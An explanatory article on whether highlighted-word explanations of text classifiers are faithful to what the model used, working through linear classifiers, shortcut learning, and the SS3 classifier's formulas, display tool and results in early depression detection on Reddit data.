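# Highlighted explanations of text classifiers and whether they show what the model used

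## Text classifiers, highlighted evidence and what makes an explanation faithful

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and researchers have built others that tell positive film reviews from negative ones or attach diagnosis codes to hospital records. Many tools explain a classifier's decision with a highlight display, which colours words, sentences or posts in the original text by their score as evidence for a class. Anyone can read the display without training and see at a glance whether the evidence looks sensible, but the colours don't show whether the classifier used that evidence.

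### From text to class

A text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens to compute a score for each category, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and applies a rule to choose the class. Often the rule is to choose the most probable category. If a text can belong to several categories, the classifier instead assigns every category whose probability exceeds a threshold. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes models that do this for hospital discharge summaries, computing a probability for every code in the International Classification of Diseases. The summaries that the study's medical annotators worked through average about 1,700 tokens and about fifteen codes each, so highlighted snippets can reduce the amount of text someone has to search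 when checking a single code.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, where training gives each word a fixed weight and a text's score is the sum of its words' weights. Suppose a linear classifier trained on film reviews receives the sentence "A dull plot, yet Spielberg makes it shine". The weights are −1.2 for "dull", +0.8 for "shine", +1.5 for "Spielberg" and zero for the other words. The score s is −1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 1.1. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns that score into a probability of about 0.75 that the review is positive. Since 0.75 is above one half, the classifier labels the review "positive".

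On screen, the user might see "Spielberg" in deep green, "shine" in a paler green and "dull" in red. Real displays vary. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes a fake-news detector built on the language model BERT. Its explanations highlight words and show their weights, with a higher weight meaning that the word pushes the text further towards "fake". In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) gave professional moderators at Snapchat a more structured display, which showed a reported post with highlighted spans and a legend identifying which span named the target of the attack, which the protected characteristic and which the dehumanising comparison.

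People use these displays for different purposes. A developer wants to know why the classifier got a case wrong. A moderator has a few seconds to decide whether a post breaks the rules. A clinician wants to check that a suggested diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A person judged by the model may want to contest the outcome. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of American lenders, who must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. Credit models score application data and seldom prose, but explanations of text classifiers need the same accuracy. An inaccurate explanation could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing, or a lender to name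 an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic.

### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had been conflating. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces human readers, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

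The Spielberg sentence pulls the two apart. A person looking for the evidence that the review is positive would highlight "shine", so a display that coloured only "shine" would be plausible. Deleting words one at a time shows how far it would be from faithful:

| Deleted word | Its weight | New score | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| dull | −1.2 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
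| shine | +0.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Spielberg | +1.5 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Without "shine" the review still counts as positive. Without the director's name it becomes negative.

A classifier that calls a film good because of a name is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) characterise shortcuts by how they fail. A rule that uses one does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change, whereas the intended solution keeps working. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, because the two shapes appeared in different corners of the training images.

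The weights above are fictional, but real classifiers learn the same kind of shortcut. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a linear classifier on sentences from film reviews and found that "spielberg" was a strongly positive word, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The surname of the action-film actor Steven Seagal counted against a film more heavily than the word "failure". To separate genuine evidence from spurious, they paired sentences that had different words in similar contexts and checked whether the label changed. They matched a phrase about Spielberg's direction with one about the direction of someone called Kevin. Both reviews were positive, which suggests that the name did not affect the label. The shortcut does harm when Spielberg makes a bad film, and sooner in toxicity detection, where classifiers can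 treat the names of ethnic groups as evidence of abuse because those groups are so often its victims.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a starker error, in which a trained classifier labelled "Really good movie" negative. The word "good" had a weight of +0.231, but "movie" had a weight of −0.236 because reviewers who wrote "movie" tended to give low ratings, while those who wrote "film" tended to give high ones. A person marking the evidence in that sentence by hand would not highlight "movie".

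Larger neural models also learn such associations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a neural language model trained on reviews ends up aligning "Spielberg" with words that are actually positive. But a suspicious pattern in the data does not show whether a given model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Editing this pattern out of the text did not shift the predictions of BERT or the related model RoBERTa in the way that reliance on it would imply. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Two models trained on the same data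 may therefore need different highlights for the same sentence, and studying the data or the sentence will not reveal which highlights each model needs.

This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's reason for keeping human opinion out of the assessment of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlights with evidence that human annotators marked has the same defect, because it measures what the model ought to have used. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because coloured content words would go with correct answers, but the colours would have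 nothing to do with how the model worked. The Snapchat experiment is a milder, real case. The structured highlights made moderators 7.4% faster, but the highlights came from a dataset of human annotations, so there was no model for them to be faithful to.

They use a courtroom example to show the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A convincing explanation gives the judge no reason to look further, as an odd one would, and the defendant cannot contest grounds that nobody has disclosed. This is a thought experiment, and how much the danger matters depends on how the explanation is used. For a moderator who only needs a pointer to the offending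 phrase, and then reads it, it matters much less if the classifier reacted to something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want to judge the faithfulness of an explanation method by degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will inevitably fail to match the computation on some inputs. A critic can always find such an input, and by 2020 a series of papers had done so for one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is good enough for the purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts this graded view. The argument applies less to a small linear classifier, where the complete list of weights is the computation. It applies somewhat more when a display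 drops the small weights or rounds the rest into a few shades.

The word "shine" alone gives a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69, which is enough for a positive verdict. Colouring it is therefore defensible if a highlight means "these words suffice", but wrong if it means "the verdict depends on these words". Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified" in this way: everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate, but colouring a word doesn't specify what the explanation should be accurate about. Numerical tests of faithfulness can disagree for this reason, and which meaning matters depends solely on how the explanation is used. A refused applicant, for instance, needs to know what the refusal depended on.

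### Where the colours come from

The numbers behind a highlight display form an attribution, which lists how much each word or segment contributed to the prediction. For the Spielberg sentence the attribution is (0, −1.2, 0, 0, +1.5, 0, 0, +0.8). A rationale is a subset of the text offered as the evidence, without numbers. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe it as a mask of ones and zeros laid over the input. A tool can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the words with the highest scores. Keeping two leaves "Spielberg" and "shine", and the reader no longer learns that the name counted nearly twice as much as the verb, or that "dull" counted against the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale" because it suggests that somebody chose the words to justify a decision. The term is still in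 use, and it need not imply any intent.

Either form can be built-in or post hoc. A built-in explanation consists of quantities the model itself uses to predict, such as the weights of the linear classifier. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that most highlight explanations are post hoc, so developers can apply them to an existing model without changing or retraining it. The drawback is that the explanation and the prediction come from different computations. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single input and takes the word scores from the simple model. Palikhe and colleagues point out that these scores often fail to add up to the original model's output, whereas the scores in the linear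 example add up exactly, to 1.1.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that built-in explanations are faithful, and hold that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any post hoc method. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many neural networks that controls how much each token feeds into a later step. Many researchers read attention weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies cast doubt on this reading. The weights do contribute to the prediction, but so do many other parts of the network, and the network may have blended information from neighbouring words into a token before the attention weight applies to it. The linear classifier avoids this problem because it does nothing with a word except add its weight.

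### Three questions inside the word "trust"

Developers of explanation methods often say that the methods are meant to make users trust the model. This combines three separate questions: whether the explanation accurately shows what the model used, whether the model is right, and whether users rely on the model when, and only when, it is right.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. Suppose the film classifier is given the review "A dull plot that even Spielberg cannot save", again with zero weight for every other word. The score is −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3, the probability is 0.57, and the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. A faithful display shows the director's name as the only evidence in favour, and an alert user overrules the label. On the first review, where "positive" was correct, the faithful display also gives most of the credit to the name, so the same user may reasonably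 distrust the label and reject a right answer. The plausible display with "shine" in green would have led to a better decision on that review, but it would have hidden the weakness that caused the error on the other one.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning a specific behaviour that the user counts on. For example, a model can deserve trust to give correct answers but not to treat different races equally. In this account, trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Confidence that comes from a polished interface is therefore unwarranted, even when the model happens to be good. Attractive colouring in a highlight display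 can raise confidence in the same unwarranted way.

Reliance, by contrast, is something people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. People may have to depend on a system they distrust, or may ignore one they like, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of which answers they accepted and which of those were correct.

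## How SS3 scores words and colours its evidence

SS3 is a text classifier that uses the same numbers to classify a text and to colour it. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) introduced it in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, where the task was to use Reddit users' posts to identify those who might be depressed. They wanted a classifier that could update its result as new posts arrived and justify its decisions, since those decisions might affect people's lives. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow from word counts to colours.

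### From word counts to global values

Training SS3 consists of counting. For each category, SS3 keeps a dictionary of the words in that category's training texts and how often each one occurs. From these counts it computes the global value gv(w,c), a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly word w belongs to category c, by multiplying three factors:

gv(w,c) = lv(w,c) × sg(w,c) × sn(w,c)

The first factor, the local value, measures how common the word is within the category:

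lv(w,c) = (tf(w,c) / max tf(c))^σ

Here tf(w,c) is the word's count in the category, and max tf(c) is the count of the category's most frequent word, which is nearly always a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"). Dividing by that count puts large and small categories on the same scale, with the most common stop words close to 1 in every category. The exponent σ, called "smoothness", is set between 0 and 1, and lower values narrow the gap between common and rare words. A word that occurs once for every 10,000 occurrences of "the" has a local value of 0.0001 when σ is 1, and 0.01 when σ is 0.5. Burdisso and colleagues suggest a value of about 0.5, because otherwise a small group of very common words would overshadow the important ones.

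The significance factor compares the word's local value in one category with its local values in the others:

sg(w,c) = ½ tanh(4 (lv(w,c) − M) / (λD) − 2) + ½

M is the median of the word's local values over all categories. D measures their spread as the median absolute deviation, which is their median distance from M. The tanh function is S-shaped, and the word's significance in a category rises from about 0.02 when its local value there equals M to 0.5 when it exceeds M by λD/2 and 0.98 when it exceeds M by λD. With a larger λ, the local value must exceed M by more for the word to count as significant.

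The last factor, the sanction, reduces the score of a word that is significant in several categories:

sn(w,c) = (1 − S / (k − 1))^ρ

There are k categories, and S is the sum of the word's significance in all of them except c. If the word is significant only in c, S is close to 0 and the word keeps its full value. If it is significant almost everywhere, S approaches k − 1 and the factor approaches 0. The setting ρ controls how sharply the factor falls as S rises. When S / (k − 1) is 0.4, the factor is 0.6 with ρ at 1 and 0.36 with ρ at 2.

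Burdisso and colleagues illustrate the product with three words and the categories food, technology and business:

| Word and category | Local value | Significance | Sanction | Global value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", any category | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.046 |
| "bread", food | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.611 |
| "apple", technology | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.357 |

"The" is about equally common in all three categories, so it keeps only 5% of its local value. "Bread" stands out only in food and keeps 94%. "Apple" stands out in technology and, to some degree, in at least one other category, so it keeps about half. These numbers are invented for illustration, and elsewhere in the same paper "apple" scores 0.8 for technology.

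### From words to a whole text

A word's confidence vector lists its global value for each category in a fixed order. With the order travel, technology, business and food, the paper's vector for "apple" is (0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.75) and its vector for "the" is (0, 0, 0, 0). To classify a text, SS3 splits it into paragraphs, sentences and words, looks up the word vectors, and combines them level by level until one vector remains for the whole text. The "summary operator" used at each level can be any function that turns several vectors into one, but the authors' own software adds them by default, according to PySS3's *The SS3 Classification Model*.

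The paper's worked example is a text of two sentences:

| Text | Travel | Technology | Business | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple was developed with a Web Browser that didn't support cookies" | 0.10 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "The company decided to remove it from the market" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Whole text | 0.15 | 3.65 | 2.00 | 0.15 |

A decision rule then turns the final vector (0.15, 3.65, 2.0, 0.15) into a label. Taking the highest total gives technology, but the rule in the example also accepts business because 2.0 is close enough to 3.65. According to its reference manual, PySS3 makes that judgement for texts that may have several labels by clustering the totals into two groups and returning the categories in the higher one.

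If someone later adds a third sentence, SS3 only has to add that sentence's vector to the total to get the same result as processing the whole text again. This is why the classifier suits a stream of posts.

### The Live Test

The same three researchers released SS3 as a Python package, which they describe in *PySS3* (2019). It includes the Live Test, a browser tool that a developer can open with one line of code. The left side lists test documents by category, with the percentage that the model classified correctly and an exclamation mark beside each error. When the user selects a document, the tool shows the classification result with the coloured text beneath it.

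The user can colour the text by paragraph, sentence or n-gram (a single word or short sequence of words), and can view sentences and words together. A sentence gets its colour from its own summed vector, so the user can find the strongest sentence first and then look inside it for the words responsible. In the depression paper, Burdisso and colleagues present one person's post history this way, showing a list of posts shaded by their score for "depressed", then the sentences of one post, and finally its words.

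The Live Test can also show several categories at once, each in its own colour. In the authors' screenshot, the opening sentence belongs to several topics, the next one moves to sports, and from the word "Meanwhile" onwards the text is mainly about technology. A few words, such as "investment" and "engage", are green, the colour for business. The user can edit the document or type a new one and classify it again. A developer who suspects that the label depends on one word can delete that word and check whether the label changes.

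The tool shades each block in proportion to the confidence values that the classification has already produced, so these displays are built-in explanations, although Burdisso and colleagues call them "post-hoc explanations". By default, the package computes each word's confidence value by applying a final transformation to its global value, so a word's shade may not exactly match the published formula.

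The package's `extract_insight` function can also return the evidence as a list of text fragments. By default, as PySS3 documents, each fragment includes the word that scored and the three words on either side of it. The extra words make the fragment readable but may have contributed nothing, in which case a reader who takes the whole fragment as evidence will overestimate how much of the text the model used.

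### Why addition makes the colours faithful

When every operator is an addition, a text's score for a category is the sum of its words' scores. Deleting a word lowers the total by exactly that word's score, whatever the other words are. Deleting the second sentence of the example lowers the business score by 1.9, to 0.1, as the sentence's colour would suggest. The display is therefore faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg demand that built-in explanations be tested like any other. That is easy here, because the only thing to check is that the software adds the numbers it displays.

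Other operators break the guarantee. If a developer combines sentences by taking the maximum in each category, technology scores 3.45 and the 0.2 from the second sentence has no effect, but the display would still give that sentence a faint technology colour. PySS3 lets developers substitute any function. Its example keeps only the first sentence's vector, a choice the manual says makes no real sense. With that function, the colours on every later sentence would have nothing to do with the prediction.

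Even when SS3 combines scores by addition, the colours for a single category show only part of the reason for a decision. SS3's scores are never negative, so a word can count against a category only by adding to a rival's score. Deleting "apple", for example, removes 0.8 from technology but also 0.75 from food, so technology's lead over food shrinks by only 0.05. A display shaded for technology alone would make "apple" look like a strong reason to choose technology over food, though it hardly helps to decide between them. The shaded post history likewise shows only each post's score for "depressed", whereas under the authors' simplest rule the alarm depends on whether the total for "depressed" exceeds the total for the other category.

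When SS3 cannot classify a text, there is nothing to colour, and the package assigns a fallback category that no word in the text accounts for. For single-label tasks, this is the most probable category by default.

The colours also depend on σ, λ and ρ, which developers normally tune for predictive performance. In one demonstration in *PySS3*, changing ρ did not seem to affect performance. But ρ determines how much SS3 lowers the score of a word like "apple" for belonging to several categories, so two equally accurate models could colour the same text differently. Each display would be faithful to its own model, and developers could not choose between them on accuracy.

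### Naive Bayes and linear classifiers

Older classifiers also add up word scores. Multinomial Naive Bayes estimates P(w|c), the probability that a word picked at random from category c is w, and sums the logarithms of these probabilities over the text. Burdisso and colleagues note that this is a special case of SS3 in which log P(w|c) replaces the global value. They found that these weights were a poor guide to which words had mattered. The probabilities of all the words in a category must sum to 1, and the vocabulary is large, so almost every probability is tiny and the logarithms are hard to tell apart. The weights also reflect only frequency within the category, so stop words rank highest. If "the" makes up 5% of the words in food texts and "bread" makes up 0.05%, their natural logarithms are −3.0 and −7.6, and a display of these numbers would favour "the".

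This is a good objection to displaying log P(w|c), but Naive Bayes can provide a better number. It chooses between two categories by comparing their sums, so a word affects the choice only through the difference between its two logarithms. Suppose "the" makes up 4.9% of the words in business texts and "bread" 0.001%. The difference between food and business is then 0.02 for "the" and 3.9 for "bread". Displaying the differences would leave "the" almost blank and highlight "bread", and the numbers would still add up to the model's preference, apart from a constant for how common each category is. Words that favour business would have negative scores. With more than two categories, the developer has to decide which pair to compare, so SS3's single score per category is more convenient.

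Linear classifiers are additive in the same way, as in the Spielberg example. But Burdisso and colleagues describe all 30 systems entered in the depression-detection competition as black boxes, including those built on Naive Bayes. That description is too harsh for the additive systems, because their developers could have displayed the weights.

SS3's advantage is that its weights are easier to trace. A word's global value depends only on its own counts, the count of the most common word in each category, and the three settings. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, fits all its weights together, so the weight of "movie" depends partly on which other words tend to appear in the same reviews. Many linear classifiers also scale each text's word counts to a standard length, so deleting one word slightly changes what all the others contribute. But because SS3 scores each word separately,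 it double counts overlapping evidence. If "Prozac" and "antidepressant" usually appear together, SS3 gives each of them full weight, whereas a jointly fitted model can divide the weight between them.

### Stop words and the size of the gap

SS3's published formula for significance doesn't ensure that the classifier ignores stop words such as "the" and "of", which would be useless to most readers if highlighted. *τ-SS3* (2019), a paper on an extension of the classifier, states that the global value of every stop word is close to 0 by definition, and that developers need not remove stop words beforehand. The formula's failure to ensure this is easiest to see with two categories, as in depression detection or sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

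Let a and b be a word's two local values, with a the larger. The median M is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both values lie (a − b)/2 away from it, so the median absolute deviation D is also (a − b)/2. In the category with the larger value, the fraction inside the formula becomes

(a − M) / (λD) = ((a − b)/2) / (λ(a − b)/2) = 1/λ

The gap a − b has cancelled out. Every word has the same significance, ½ tanh(4/λ − 2) + ½, in whichever category uses it relatively more, however slight the difference, and a significance of almost 0 in the other. With λ at 1, the value in the authors' first experiment, that constant is 0.98. The sanction is then practically 1, and the global value is 98% of the local value. With food and business as the only categories and some invented frequencies, the result is:

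| Word | Local value in food | Local value in business | Significance in food | Global value in food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| "bread" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The word "the" scores more than four times as high as "bread" as evidence that a text is about food. Changing λ doesn't fix this, because it rescales both scores alike. If a word's two local values are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

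Adding a third category doesn't fix the formula. The middle one of three local values is the median, so its significance is always about 0.02, and the lowest value gets even less. With λ at 1, the highest gets at least 0.98, however close together the three values are. The formula therefore cannot produce the 0.05 that the paper's example gives "the" in every category. Nor can it produce the sanction of 0.6 for "apple" at ordinary values of ρ, because only one of three categories can be significant. The formula fails because D scales with the gaps it is used to assess, so for any number of categories, multiplying all the gaps by the same factor leaves the significance unchanged.

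Yet the results that Burdisso and colleagues report from their two-category depression model look the way they intended. Their plot of global values for "depressed" shows the whole stop-word region near zero. Under the printed equation, only the stop words relatively more common in the other group's posts would be there. Their 100 highest-scoring words include "Prozac", although the equation would have filled the list with much more common words. The code behind the experiments almost certainly computed significance differently from the printed equation.

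PySS3's reference manual lists two methods for computing significance, "vanilla" and the default "xai", but gives no formula for either, and PySS3's *Change Log* records no correction up to version 0.6.4. The default method probably differs from the printed formula. According to the manual, the function `get_stopwords` returns the words whose significance is below 0.01 in every category. Under the printed formula it could never return a word, because at least one of a word's local values must be at or above the median, where significance is at least 0.018. One way to repair the formula is to divide the gap by the smaller of the two local values, which would give "the" a significance of about 0.02 and "bread" almost exactly 1. Developers can check their own models with `print_ngram_info`, which prints the local value, significance, sanction and global value of any word.

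The colours are still faithful to the model. If a model gives "the" a score of 0.90, it also adds 0.90 to the total, so a bright "the" accurately shows what the model used, even if the model is odd. But someone who explains the colours by citing the paper could be wrong, because the colours follow what the code computes, which can differ from what the paper describes.

Whether a classifier should ignore stop words is also debatable. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of classifiers for legal texts, traces the habit of deleting them to mid-century information retrieval. The reasons were a smaller index and Hans Peter Luhn's claim that words of middling frequency are best at telling documents apart. Neither concerned predictive accuracy. Burdisso and colleagues use Luhn's idea to support giving mid-frequency words the highest global values. But they cite earlier research in which depressed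 students used "I", "me" and "my" more often than other students did. A depression classifier that scored all very common words near zero would discard that evidence.

### Word sequences

SS3 treats a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order. In an example from *τ-SS3*, the classifier must label a text that mentions machine learning, video games and self-driving cars as either technology or sports. It chooses sports because it scores "machine" and "learning", or "video" and "game", as unrelated words. Displaying those scores would faithfully show what the classifier used and help a developer see what had gone wrong.

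The extension, τ-SS3, scores sequences of words with the same three factors, except that the local value now compares a sequence's count with that of the most frequent sequence of the same length in the category. τ-SS3 builds a prefix tree for each category, in which every path from the root represents a sequence and the node at the end of the path holds that sequence's count. When it learns from the phrase "Mobile APIs, for mobile developers", it creates a node for "mobile", with a count of 2, and beneath it nodes for "mobile APIs" and "mobile developers". Another branch runs from "for" through "for mobile" to "for mobile developers". The comma ends any sequence in progress, so the tree has no node for "APIs for".

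To classify a sentence, τ-SS3 follows its words down each category's tree until the path ends, then picks the sequence along the way with the highest global value. In the example "Machine learning is being widely used", it picks "machine learning", which scores 0.23 for technology, over "machine", then starts again from "is". Each word belongs to exactly one chosen sequence, so the scores still add up to the total. In the depression display, "kill myself" and "I was feeling" are now each highlighted as a single unit.

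Using word sequences had only a small effect on accuracy. Burdisso and colleagues compared the two versions, with identical settings, on three tasks from eRisk, a series of competitions in spotting at-risk users early. The main measure was an error score that penalises late alarms as well as wrong ones. The error fell from 8.12% to 7.70% and from 6.35% to 6.17% on two depression tasks, and from 6.69% to 6.26% on an anorexia task. They say the improvement was not significant. On the first task, recall, the share of depressed users that the system found, rose from 0.63 to 0.77, while precision, the share of alarms that were right, fell from 0.44 to 0.43. The better argument for sequences is that "kill myself" highlighted as a phrase means more to a reader than the two words shaded separately.

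The experiments limited sequences to three words because longer limits performed worse. To save memory, the authors also deleted from the tree, after every million words, any sequence that had occurred ten times or fewer. A model with these limits cannot connect "not" with "depressed" in "not in the least depressed". It would count "depressed" as evidence of depression and colour it accordingly.

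### Why "Dota" counts as a sign of depression

Most of the 100 words that scored highest for "depressed" are unsurprising, such as "psychiatrist", "insomnia" and the names of antidepressants. Others concern skin care, such as "acne" and "Neutrogena", or multiplayer video games, such as "mana", "gank", "MMR" and "Dota", the name of one such game. Burdisso and colleagues noticed these words and wrote that a reliable analysis would need mental health professionals.

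If the display colours the word "Dota" in a post, it is right to do so, because the word did raise the score. A developer can look up the counts and see that the depressed group used the word relatively more often, but can't learn why from them. People with depression may spend more time on such games. Or a few devoted players could have produced the whole effect, since the training set had only 83 users in the depressed group and SS3 counts occurrences of a word without recording who wrote them. Checking how many users mentioned Dota would help to separate these explanations, but it requires going back to the original posts.

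The colours also don't show how the training data was collected, which may affect even the unsurprising words. The creators of the dataset found the depressed group by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and checking the matches by hand. The word "psychiatrist" may therefore partly indicate that someone has a diagnosis and is willing to write about it. Some of the depressed users whom SS3 missed had written only about subjects like sport and music, and Burdisso and colleagues could not find any signs of depression in their posts either. Some of its apparent false alarms were users who did seem to be depressed, which suggests that their labels were wrong.

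Whether a weight is justified depends on what the classifier is for. If "Dota" reflects the habits of a few people in one dataset, it is a shortcut and will probably fail on users from elsewhere. If the association holds for other users, it may help decide whose posts a professional should read first, but still be a poor reason to tell someone they show signs of depression. A clinician might well accept "Prozac" as evidence and reject "Dota", but SS3 will give both words the same shade if their scores are similar.

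## How incremental classifiers accumulate evidence and decide when to stop

In early risk detection, a system reads people's posts as they appear and tries to spot those with signs of a condition such as depression or anorexia. After each post, it must either raise an alarm about the author or wait for the next post. Waiting brings more evidence but delays help for someone who may be in danger. In the eRisk competitions, a system can't withdraw an alarm, but if it waits, it can still raise one after any later post.

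In *UNSL at eRisk 2021*, Loyola, Burdisso and colleagues (2021) use a classifier to assess the user from the posts available so far and a stopping rule to determine whether that evidence is enough for an alarm. The rule can be a fixed threshold, a comparison with other users or another trained model. An alarm therefore depends on both the evidence in the words and the stopping rule, but highlighting the words shows only the evidence.

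### The price of a late alarm

Ordinary accuracy takes no account of delay, so the creators of eRisk's depression dataset proposed a measure called ERDE, the early risk detection error. It assigns every user a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. Burdisso and colleagues give these costs for the 2017 depression task:

| What the system did | Cost |
|---|---|
| Raised no alarm for a user who was not depressed | 0 |
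| Raised an alarm for a user who was not depressed | 0.13 |
| Raised no alarm for a depressed user | 1 |
| Raised an alarm for a depressed user after k posts | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)) |

The number o is a deadline, 5 posts for ERDE5 and 50 for ERDE50. Almost all of the increase in the penalty for delay happens near the deadline. Under ERDE50, the penalty for an alarm is 0.007 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. Alarms at the 10th and 40th posts therefore count as equally good, and an alarm at the 60th post counts as no better than no alarm.

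ERDE penalises one missed user about as much as nearly eight false alarms, so a developer who minimises it will favour rules that raise many alarms, and raise them early. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez report in *UNSL at eRisk 2019* (2019) that SS3 classified users after the second or third post on average in that year's anorexia task. Between 57% and 69% of its alarms were false, depending on the version.

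### Two running totals

For this kind of task SS3 keeps one confidence vector per user, which is the sum of the vectors of all the words the user has written so far:

d = Σ gv(w)

The vector has one component for "at risk" and one for "not at risk". When a new post arrives, SS3 scores its words, adds the scores to the two totals and can then discard the text. Processing n posts therefore takes n steps, or O(n). A classifier that rebuilds its input from the whole history after every post has to process 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 posts, or O(n²). For a history of 624 posts, about the average for the non-depressed test users in 2017, that means 195,000 steps instead of 624. In a trial where every classifier processed posts one at a time, SS3 finished the test set in 3.7 minutes, while a support vector machine, another standard classifier, took 73.9 minutes.

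Part of that gap comes from the implementation, because Burdisso and colleagues timed versions that rebuilt the whole input vector whenever a post arrived. With a linear classifier, a developer could instead store each user's word counts and update the score only for the words in the new post.

The two totals can be plotted as curves against the number of posts. SS3's scores are never negative, so neither curve can fall, and the simplest stopping rule raises the alarm when the "depressed" curve rises above the other. For subject 9579, a depressed Reddit user in the dataset, this happens at the 66th post. SS3's explanation combines the curves, which show when the alarm came, with the coloured post history, which shows which posts contributed to it. The user mentions a therapist and suicidal feelings in post 60, a wife who wants a divorce in post 61, and a choice of characters for a video game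 in post 62. The total at the 66th post includes the scores of the previous 65, so a reader shouldn't expect that post alone to explain the alarm.

Burdisso and colleagues warn against reading the curves as a record of mood. A steep stretch means the user wrote many words typical of the depressed group, which can happen simply because the posts were long.

The published history shades posts only by their score for "depressed", so a long post that scored 3.0 for "depressed" and 3.4 for "not depressed" would look bright even though it moved the user away from an alarm. In the 2019 competition, Burdisso and colleagues estimated each user's risk as the difference between the two totals, which passed zero at the 42nd post for one user with anorexia. If a display coloured each post by the difference between its own two scores, with one colour for positive values and another for negative, those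 values would add up to the user's estimated risk.

### What SS3 achieved on the 2017 data

The training set had 83 depressed users and 403 control users, and the test set had 52 depressed users and 349 control users. The organisers divided each test user's history into ten equal chunks, and after each chunk a system could raise an alarm or wait for the next one. Eight research groups entered 30 systems. Burdisso and colleagues ran SS3 on the same data afterwards, with two stopping rules. The simple rule raised an alarm when the "depressed" total exceeded the other total. The slope rule also raised one if the "depressed" total grew more than four times as fast as the other during a chunk.

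| System | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS3, simple rule | 12.60% | 8.12% | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| SS3, slope rule | 12.70% | 7.72% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Best competition entry on each measure | 12.70% | 9.68% | – | – |
| A system that never raises an alarm | 12.97% | 12.97% | – | 0 |

The last row follows from the definition, since never raising an alarm adds an error of 1 for each of the 52 depressed users out of 401. SS3's winning ERDE5 is barely better than the score in that row. A chunk held about 36 posts for an average depressed user, so most alarms came after the five-post deadline however good the classifier was. The ERDE50 results are more informative, and SS3 clearly beat the entries on that measure.

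The slope rule's extra gain is less certain. A difference of 0.40 points over 401 users equals 1.6 missed users. Burdisso and colleagues describe adding the rule to catch cases like subject 1914, a depressed user whom the simple rule had missed. That user is in the test set, so the test result probably overstates the rule's benefit. In their second experiment, where SS3 read single posts instead of chunks, the slope rule scored 7.3% on ERDE50, while the simple rule and the support vector machine both scored 7.2%.

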